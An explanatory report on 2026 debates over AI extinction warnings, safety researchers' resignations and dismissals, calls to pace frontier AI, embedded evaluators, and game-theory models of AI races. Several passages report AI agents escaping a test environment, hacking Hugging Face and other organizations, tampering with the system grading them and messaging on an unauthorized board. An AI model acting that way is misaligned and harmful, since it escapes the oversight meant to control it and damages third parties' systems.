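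The warnings do not appear to have earned companies much trust. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (May 2026), Musk's warnings made an impression on many respondents, but most did not trust him to manage the risk. Gallup (2026) found that Americans had become less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Academics in the field also have a credibility problem. *Public Perceptions of AI Science and Scientists Relatively More Negative* found that Americans viewed AI scientists less favorably than climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences.

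In July 2026, the consultancy Engagious told focus groups, separated by sex and political leaning, that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei did. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), this was fairly convincing to liberals but not to conservatives. In new sessions in August, Engagious replaced the appeal to the three men with an account of how OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's servers. Participants who would earlier have dismissed such dangers as fearmongering now took them seriously. The groups were small and Engagious also changed other parts of the script, so it is impossible to say how much of the difference came from dropping the executives.

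In the July sessions, participants supported all six proposed safety measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, campaigners for regulation may not need the executives' warnings. But a long argument about extinction can change people's minds. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. Among those who had known little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the risk and nobody lowered it. Among the self-described experts, nobody raised their estimate and 20% lowered it. People had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares runs MIRI, so the result is weak evidence of how an executive's warning affects the general public.

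None of these studies compared how similar groups responded to the same warning when it came from an executive, an academic or an official. Their results therefore can't show how much of the response was due to the speaker and how much to the warning itself.

### Present and future harms together

Much of the argument over distraction arises because people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Bristow and colleagues note that many people who concentrate on present harms consider out-of-control AI very unlikely or impossible in the foreseeable future. To them, time spent on it is wasted. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will think the subject deserves far more time than it gets, even if some of that time comes from other problems. Better data on news coverage or funding would not settle this disagreement.

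The risks that experts prioritize also span present and future harms. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts each chose the three of 24 risks that concerned them most for the years to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5% of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8%, followed by the centralization of power with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. AI already contributes to all three, and each could become much worse.

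The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* makes a similar point about loss of control. It argues that the summer's hacking incidents made the danger a present one, and calls for aggressive regulation. The magazine published it only weeks before the article that blamed talk of extinction for hiding AI's role in war.

Bristow and colleagues also observe that people who worry about present harms and people who worry about extinction support many of the same policy proposals. Some practical measures would also serve both groups. If the software maintainers who asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly had more help fixing them, their software would be safer from both today's criminals and a future AI system that nobody controls.

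## People who warned and left, and executives who build without warning

Several prominent researchers who gave up jobs or shares, or never had a stake in a frontier lab, say AI could kill everyone. Some of the executives who have earned the most from AI spent years telling people not to worry. This is mostly the opposite of what one would expect if leaders warned about AI because warnings help their companies. People with no share in those companies would then have less reason to warn, and anyone who profits from AI would be tempted to join in.

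### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He told the New York Times that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself by thinking somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. This is the race argument applied to work already done. He had once expected AI to take 30 to 50 years or more to surpass people, but no longer did. One reason was that copies of a model can each learn something different and share it by exchanging parameters, which is faster than people teaching one another.

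Hinton said he left so that he could discuss the dangers without considering the effect on Google, which he thought had acted very responsibly. He had not signed the pause letter that March because he did not want to criticize Google or other companies while he still had the job. His stake had therefore kept him quiet, the opposite of what the marketing explanation predicts. The financial sacrifice was probably modest, because he and two students had sold their start-up to Google for $44 million a decade earlier. He also said he was getting too old for technical work.

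Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, had no job at a frontier lab to leave. He signed the pause letter, told the BBC in May 2023 that he felt "lost" over his life's work, and then turned his research to safety. In 2025 he stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the research institute he had founded, to run LawZero, a nonprofit that tries to build AI without goals of its own. Warning people meant admitting that his most celebrated work might do great harm. But he now has a stake in the warnings too, because LawZero started with about $30 million from donors, including Tallinn, who take the danger seriously.

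### Coxon resigns and Hubinger stays

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had joined OpenAI in 2023 before moving to Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, in which it learns from very large amounts of data. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ..."

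Coxon objected to the race between AI companies and did not accuse Anthropic of breaking its own rules. He had not personally seen it compromise on safety to stay ahead of rivals, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. TheWrap quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while people at Anthropic understood it but believed they had to build the technology themselves because no one else would act responsibly.

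Anthropic gives employees no shares until they have worked there for six months, and Coxon left after four, about ten weeks before the company's record share offering. He kept his OpenAI shares, whose value he has not disclosed. At Stanford University in November he called them "blood money" but said he liked money, according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that after people mocked him for it, he promised to give the shares' full value to AI safety organizations. The shares he gave up at Anthropic are better evidence of his sincerity than this promise, because he gave them up before he had public attention. He also accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives even though owning its shares gave him a financial reason not to.

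Giving up shares is evidence of conviction only if the person cares about them. Ivan Vendrov resigned from Anthropic in April 2023 after about eight months because he thought it was putting commercial work first and doubted that its approach to safety would work for stronger systems. He left before receiving any shares, but NDTV's *Why An Anthropic Employee Quit After Just Eight Months* reports that he had not thought about them until a friend expressed surprise.

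Some AI enthusiasts see Coxon's exit as part of a coordinated plot to win rules that favor the biggest companies. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he made the decision alone, then asked for advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his message. Their help partly explains how his post reached such a large audience, but not why he gave up the shares.

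Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon within a day and kept his job. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, though he considered the risk from present models low. He said Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that more senior employees were generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*.

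An advertisement that used fear would describe a product as dangerously powerful but in safe hands. Hubinger contradicted the claim about safe hands while his employer was preparing to sell shares. But he is not known to have lost anything by it, and Amodei soon said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the two researchers as agreeing about the danger but disagreeing about whether competition justifies continuing to work.

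### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman described this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave ("exit") or stay and object ("voice"). A credible threat to leave makes complaints more powerful. But if the people who care most leave first, the organization loses its best critics.

Hirschman also noticed that exit offers little protection when an organization's mistakes affect everyone. A researcher who quits a lab still lives with what it builds. The greater the danger seems, the stronger the argument for staying to prevent something worse, and a person can repeat that argument for years.

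OpenAI lost many of its critics in 2024. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including two whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for allegedly leaking information. Jan Leike, who co-led a team working on the control of superintelligent AI, said the team had struggled to get computing power, though OpenAI had promised it 20% of the company's total. OpenAI then closed the team and moved its work elsewhere in the company. Leike joined Anthropic, so his exit strengthened a competitor. Kokotajlo's exit led OpenAI to release most former employees from their promises not to criticize it, after the public learned that he had refused to sign such a promise.

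Coxon's exit drew far more attention, and days later Amodei published his essay asking the industry to slow down. Employees who stayed had already built support for this. In July, after the attack on Hugging Face, more than a thousand people at leading AI companies signed a letter calling for slower development. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Jasmine Wang, then at OpenAI, had coined the term they used, "pacing". Hubinger's agreement also made it harder to dismiss Coxon as a disgruntled former employee.

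Coxon believes that the labs talk about slowing down only to stop their staff from leaving in large numbers. If so, employees have some power because they can threaten to leave, but so far they have mostly gotten statements in return. Coxon said at Stanford that he was not sure he had been right to leave, because he might have achieved more by staying to do safety research. Tallinn, who stayed invested in Anthropic, faces a similar question about whether to keep his shares. Joe Benton took a middle course between quitting and pushing for change from inside when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August for METR, which was then studying the company from outside.

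### The dismissals at OpenAI

At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, three safety researchers who had voiced their concerns while working there. Balesni had posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what the company did, but very happy that it allowed him to say so. thezvi quotes both posts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*.

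OpenAI said the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a note reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders said the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. The leaders denied that OpenAI had ever fired anyone for raising concerns.

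Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he believes the real reason was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think. Balesni said OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denied sharing the company's intellectual property.

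Wang said OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. She wrote that she had needed the access for earlier work and could not get the IT department to remove it. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the researchers wrote that Wang told an executive when she accidentally clicked on a sensitive message.

Both accounts could be partly true. An employee can break a rule while doing useful safety work, and a company can enforce that rule more strictly against employees who cause it trouble. Outsiders would need to know what information the three had mishandled and how OpenAI had treated similar lapses by others. OpenAI gave no details and said it generally keeps employment matters private. Two of the three had helped investigate its most embarrassing incident, which makes it reasonable to suspect unequal treatment but doesn't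 prove it.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to break with METR, but it did not. On November 16, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which listed METR as one of four organizations that would assess the company's work from inside.

Their access is much narrower than the "employee-like access" Altman had promised in September. If an employee contacts Apollo Research, one of the four, without being on OpenAI's pre-approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they have a substantive conversation. A critic told NPR that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Boise State Public Radio, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. For now, an employee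 with an awkward concern may be unable to raise it without the company knowing, soon after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute about talking to outsiders.

### Executives who play the danger down

Jensen Huang led Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, until November 2026. He told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about AI and compared it to a microwave. In August 2026 he conceded that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). A few weeks later, after the heads of the labs had called for a slowdown, he told CBS there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. He called it irresponsible to scare people and said existing liability laws were enough (CBS News: *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"*).

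Huang owned about 3.61% of Nvidia, according to Onmanorama's *Nvidia CEO and co-founder Jensen Huang steps down* (2026). At the $5.3 trillion valuation CBS reported, his stake was worth about $190 billion, and a 10% fall in the share price would have cost him $19 billion. His financial incentive to calm people was at least as strong as any lab executive's incentive to frighten them. When CBS asked about this, he answered that unsafe products would reduce Nvidia's value too. He resigned on November 12 after reports about his private life, not because of his views on AI.

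Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has dismissed the danger for even longer. Cade Metz reports in *Genius Makers* that Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg did not want lawmakers to think companies like Facebook would do harm with AI. In September 2026, Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown and said each lab had the responsibility and the incentive to go at a safe pace. ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026) reports that he said Meta had delayed its AI agent, Muse, for several months to make it safer and "didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would".

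If Zuckerberg's account of the delay is right, a company can hold back a product without warning of extinction. *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* (Mathur, 2026) reports that he also supported independent evaluators. But *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down* (Barmann, 2026) points out that Meta is trying to catch up with its rivals, and an industry-wide slowdown would make that harder.

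Microsoft's position has changed the most. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told WIRED in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence arriving, or arriving fast. In a post on September 13, 2026, he welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators, and wrote that superintelligence was not worth pursuing unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control (Raj, 2026, *AI must help humanity or it's not worth pursuing*). He also argued that businesses should not depend on a single provider of models. That suits Microsoft, which offers its customers a choice of models and now builds its own.

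### Would fear sell chips and advertising?

These executives are evidence against the claim that warnings are merely marketing. If fear reliably sold AI, companies as good at selling as Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft would presumably have used it. Zuckerberg evidently expected fear to bring regulation instead. Altman and Amodei also sounded more cheerful for a time as their companies grew. Altman said in November 2023 that he thought humanity was heading for "the best world ever", and in 2024 Amodei published a long essay on AI's benefits, partly to counter his reputation for gloom. Coxon says that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press.

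Critics can reply that warnings about AI help some companies more than others. A frontier lab sells the power of its models, so a warning about that power can also advertise them. Advertisers on Facebook want to reach customers and don't care whether Meta's AI could overpower humanity. Nvidia sells more chips when more companies train models, so it would lose sales if alarmed governments limited training.

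The reply is good, but it doesn't fit every case. If frightening people increased demand for frontier models, the labs would need more chips, and Nvidia would benefit too. Microsoft had a large stake in OpenAI for years while Nadella played down the danger, and Meta trains its own advanced models. Leaders of the same company have also disagreed. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 extinction statement and Nadella did not, although both would have gained if fear had raised Microsoft's sales.

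Amodei and Musk worried about AI before they founded labs, and founded them partly for that reason. Huang and Zuckerberg, by contrast, came to AI through graphics chips and social media. People who fear AI may therefore be unusually common at the head of frontier labs, even if their warnings don't increase sales.

We still cannot infer that a particular executive is sincere. Imagine 100 lab executives, of whom 50 fear a catastrophe and 50 do not. If 40 of the fearful ones warn the public and only 10 of the others do, 80% of the warnings are sincere. If warnings are good for a lab's business, perhaps 40 of the others warn too, and the share falls to 50%. That is the same as the share of all 100 executives who are afraid, so a warning would not help us judge whether an executive is sincere. Hinton, Bengio and Coxon show that informed people can hold this fear without a lab's profits to protect,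 but we cannot infer from their example how many executives would warn without being afraid.

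## The 2026 calls to slow AI development

On September 12, 2026, four days after Coxon announced his resignation, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Anthropic had not signed the 2023 pause letter, and Amodei still thinks a pause would have made little sense then. He wrote that models were too weak to deceive people or carry out cyberattacks, so slowing down to study their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026, he thought an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted companies to continue training models but improve their abilities more slowly, so that safety work could keep up.

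That summer, lab employees had already signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI, though it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The letter had 1,224 signatures, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

### Amodei's reasons and his plan

Amodei's first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the same trend inside the company but says that no AI system can yet design its successor without people. METR's later estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled supports Amodei's claim.

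His other reason was the Hugging Face incident. In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing their hacking skills. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's servers and tried to tamper with the system grading their work. *AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that the agents also exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorized board. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

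Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei never explains how he arrived at this forecast, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its usual safeguards for the test. Both points are fair and give good reason to distrust the dates and the dollar figure. But other companies also lost control of their agents, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several cases. On July 30, Anthropic announced that a review of 141,000 test runs had found that Claude had hacked three organizations. Meta disclosed a case in August. Six days after Amodei's essay, Google admitted, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its Gemini model had broken into three companies in May. These accidents happened during tests, so they are weaker evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

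Amodei proposed three steps, which he said companies and governments did not have to take strictly in order:

1. Every frontier lab gives embedded evaluators lasting access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of AI progress, with help from their governments.
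3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China.

According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion column in The New Indian Express, Amodei divided the last step into four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

The second step may violate the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, because a court could treat an agreement between rivals to slow down as an illegal agreement to restrict output. Lawyers at Holland & Knight think existing exemptions offer only partial protection. Amodei therefore wanted a waiver, which *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls "a ruse". The law does not stop a company from admitting evaluators or delaying a model on its own, so it is no excuse for failing to do either.

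### What rivals and governments said

Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed to "pace the frontier", and said that this had been a main topic at OpenAI for weeks. He promised that OpenAI would admit embedded evaluators too. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new abilities from the public, as Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports. Withholding new abilities from the public would not have prevented the accident that alarmed Amodei, because about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released.

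The New Indian Express' columnist points out that none of the three named a rate of progress they would accept, so their endorsements committed them to nothing. He also writes that in August the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's AI company called President Trump and stopped a plan for an industry self-regulatory body because they thought it would entrench the top three labs. If that is right, a few weeks before Musk endorsed the idea of a slowdown, his company opposed a concrete plan that might have brought one about. He may have objected only to the plan's design, but he did not propose an alternative.

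Within three days of the essay, Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. "Whoever wins AI wins," he said. Altman replied indirectly that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize. The *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, called the plan an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei had given the newspaper grounds for suspicion, because he wanted the United States to slow down but also to keep its lead over China through tighter controls on chips and on the copying of American models.

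Both governments soon did more than these first responses suggested, but none of the resulting agreements limits how fast anyone develops AI. By mid-October, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to work with independent auditors or evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. During a Chinese state visit in September, the White House took steps towards a hotline with Beijing for reporting AI incidents. In November, Trump said he and President Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*.

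### Why frightened labs may keep racing

A simple game shows why a leader may be sincere in asking everyone to slow down while still developing AI. Two labs each choose to slow down or to race. If both slow down, each gets 3 points, and if both race, each gets 1. A lab that races alone gets 4, because it wins the market, and a lab that slows down alone gets 0. Whatever the other lab does, a lab gets 1 more point by racing. So both race and get 1 each, although both would prefer 3.

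This version leaves out the danger that the leaders say they fear. Suppose that if either lab races, both suffer an expected harm of 2. The payoffs to a lab become:

| The lab's choice | Rival slows, no harm counted | Rival races, no harm counted | Rival slows, harm counted | Rival races, harm counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3 | 0 | 3 | −2 |
| Race | 4 | 1 | 2 | −1 |

The lab's best choice now depends on what it expects its rival to do. If the rival slows down, the lab does better by slowing down too (3 against 2). If the rival races, the harm comes anyway, and the lab does better by racing (−1 against −2). If p is the probability that the rival slows down, the expected value of slowing down is 3p − 2(1 − p), or 5p − 2, and the expected value of racing is 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1. Slowing down is better when p is above one half.

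Whatever the level of harm H, racing always gains a lab 1, and slowing down prevents the harm only if its rival slows down too. A lab should therefore slow down when p × H is greater than 1, where p is the probability it gives to its rival slowing down. If H is 10, p only has to be above 10%. If H is less than 1, the lab will race even if it trusts its rival completely. So we can't tell from the racing alone whether a lab's leader is afraid but distrusts the competition or doesn't think the danger is very great.

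*The Manhattan Trap*, a 2025 paper about states racing to build superintelligence, calls this kind of situation a trust dilemma. It argues that mutual restraint is achievable, because states that understood the danger would prefer it to a race.

In the game, one racing lab does as much harm as two. If each racing lab instead added a harm of 2 to both labs, a lab would lose 2 by racing and gain only 1, so it should slow down even if its rival did not. Anthropic and the critics who say it sped up the race disagree about which version is closer to the truth.

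### What inspectors can and cannot show

Promises do not solve the problem of trust. In the game, a lab that intends to race gets 2 if its rival slows down and −1 if its rival races, so it wants its rival to slow down and has good reason to promise to do the same. Such a promise is not a costly signal, so the rival learns almost nothing from it.

Inspections give each lab better evidence of whether its rival is slowing down. Suppose each lab thinks there is a 40% chance that the other will slow down. Slowing down has an expected value of 0 and racing 0.2, so both race and get −1. If inspections raise their confidence to 60%, the expected value is 1 for slowing down and 0.8 for racing. Both then slow down and get 3, though neither has become more afraid or less greedy.

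A limit on the speed of AI development would be harder to verify than many weapons treaties. Amodei modeled his proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement on the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, but the New Indian Express columnist notes that those talks capped missiles, which satellites could count. The 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, but not underground tests, which other countries could not detect from a distance. A data center that is training a more powerful model looks the same from outside as one that is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside could tell the difference, but an agreement with China would require them in Chinese data centers too.

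*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to a leading country and one that is behind. In this model, a country that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the harm from losing control of AI can exceed the benefit of winning. The New Indian Express describes four possible outcomes: both countries pause, both race, both want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the other tries to overtake it. Amodei evidently expects China to try to overtake a leader that pauses, and wants to prevent this with export controls. But in the model, a greater fear of catastrophe persuades the country behind to stop, while a shortage of chips does not. This is a reason to share evidence of accidents with Beijing, which the planned hotline could make easier. Export controls could still give the leader more time to be careful, even if they never persuade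 China to stop.

### More rivals, and rivals who know more

Thirteen years before Amodei's essay, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, modeled an AI race with any number of teams. Each team has a skill level, c, and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The AI it builds then causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams.

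If two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by 0.3, the other team can beat a leader that chooses safety level s by choosing slightly less than s − 0.3. Winning this way is worth about s − 0.3 to the other team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e) × s, so it will accept defeat only if s is at most 0.3/e. When e is 1, meaning that each team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster, the leader can win with a safety level of at most 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the leader can double its safety level to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. If e is 0.3 or less, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

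More teams usually mean a smaller gap between the best two. If skill is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average gap is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. With e at 1, the average chance of disaster rises from about 67% to about 83%. DeepMind's early lead shrank in this way as other labs entered the field.

Armstrong and colleagues were also surprised to find that the danger grows when teams know more about one another's abilities, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind cuts precautions to stay in front. If the same two teams don't know their own or each other's skill, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%.

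Inspectors could still help despite this, because labs in the slowdown game need to know whether their rivals are being careful, whereas the harmful information in the race model is how capable the rivals are. Evaluators could report that a lab is keeping its promises without describing its unreleased models. They may find this difficult, because the public also wants to know how capable those models are. METR's finding that Anthropic had doubled its pace was useful to voters and legislators, but it may also have given OpenAI and Google a reason to hurry.

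### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluation partner six days after the essay. Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would test models, their safeguards and their alignment. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* says Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) instead says each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over that time. If so, Accenture would depend on AI companies for a return on its money, which would give it a reason not to offend them.

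Negotiations over what evaluators could publish were harder. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought considerable control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic became more flexible. On October 15, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, which would publish its own assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the purpose is to close the gap between what the company knows about its systems and what evaluators know.

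The six-person METR team has company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. The team cannot see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. It can remove certain narrowly defined details, but METR can object publicly to a removal without revealing what was removed. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's permission to publish.

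Mowshowitz, on his blog thezvi, called the original commitment excellent but thinks neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has given evaluators the full access it promised. OpenAI's restrictions on unapproved conversations with employees are a clear example. Anthropic looks closer to full access, at least for METR, because it encourages staff to talk to METR's team as they would to colleagues.

The team's size is a bigger weakness. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Although he preferred six people to none, he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with documents, and pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

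Karpf objects more fundamentally to Amodei's comparison with banking, where supervisors are present because the government requires it. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He predicts that evaluators who earn a fifth of that for similar work will eventually apply to Anthropic, and that those who earn as much will probably depend on the industry's money. He compares the arrangement to Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop a huge accounting fraud. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, but the American Conservative notes that some of METR's funding came from Open Philanthropy. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded that grant-maker, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister.

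These ties are a good reason to want other evaluators as well. So far they haven't kept METR from embarrassing Anthropic. METR found that the company's August risk report had understated how fast the company's work was speeding up. Such findings are valuable evidence of independence, but a law like the FRONTIER Act would protect evaluators better than the current arrangement, in which a company can decide not to invite them back.

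### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei published his second essay on November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. He set out five principles for a federal law:

- Companies would have to assess the risks of their models.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models and audit the companies.
- Embedded evaluators would become compulsory.
- Speed limits would prevent full recursive self-improvement.
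- Companies could not train or release models above certain levels of ability unless safety had improved to match.

The tests would also cover models that a company uses only internally, and regulators could block those too.

Anthropic took two further steps without waiting for a law. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, and promised to wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Amodei said no incident had caused the delay. As an experiment, the company also began waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using that model in research to make future models more capable. Lotz (2026) reports both measures in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

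Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was using the extra weeks to move more than 100 additional employees, including senior technical leaders, to safety and security. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems, and was building restricted computing clusters to make its models harder to steal. If the transferred staff would otherwise have made models more capable, moving them slows the company, which delaying a release alone may not do.

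The 14-day wait slows development only slightly for now. Fable 5.2 came out five months after Fable 5. If a new model starts helping with research every 20 weeks, a two-week wait lengthens the cycle by at most a tenth, and by less in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. But if AI shortened the cycle to four weeks, the same wait would lengthen it by up to half. A fixed wait therefore slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest, which is when Amodei thinks slowing down is most necessary. Its weakness is that Anthropic calls it an experiment and can end it.

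Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He also put their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Other news may have lifted them, but investors probably did not see the delay as a serious sacrifice.

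OpenAI had slowed down earlier, under more obvious pressure. After the Hugging Face attack, it paused reinforcement learning, which is one kind of training, and stopped work temporarily on its next-generation model, Astra. On September 28, it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised safety concerns. It also asked Congress for compulsory rules that month and announced evaluators in November. OpenAI has thus proposed or begun much of what Amodei asked for, but it has not announced a wait like Anthropic's before new models can help build their successors.

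Both companies kept releasing models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Anthropic continued to update its best models. Anthropic (November 2026) announced the latest versions in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, three weeks before Amodei revealed the delay. The testing company Artificial Analysis (November 2026) found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Customers therefore saw no sign of a slowdown. The releases did not break a promise, because Amodei had said from the start that pacing did not mean halting technical progress.

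Outsiders also cannot check that the delay was real. They never saw a schedule with pretraining in November, and Anthropic might have missed that date anyway because it lacked chips or had not finished the design. Outsiders could not check Amodei's claim about the lead he gave up with Mythos either. This time, however, METR's team has access to internal systems. If METR published whether documents from before September show the run planned for November, whether the chips were available, and what Anthropic used them for instead, the public could judge how much the company gave up.

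### Who gains if everyone slows down

Il Foglio mainly objects that Anthropic wants to raise its rivals' costs by having the state impose a burden on them that Anthropic has already accepted. Alberto, who takes Amodei's worries at face value, also notes that Amodei made the proposal when two American companies, one of them Anthropic, dominated frontier AI.

Whether a slowdown helps the leading lab depends on its design. If every lab works at half speed, a three-month lead becomes a six-month lead, because the next lab takes twice as long to reach the leader's current position. A safety check that applies above a certain level of ability narrows the lead at first, because it stops the leader while the others catch up. It helps the leader only if the others then find the check harder to pass. The New Indian Express columnist expects such checks to keep the labs in their current order, which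 could happen if the leader's methods became the official standard. Amodei has proposed both a limit on speed and checks of this kind, so who benefits would depend on how the rules were written.

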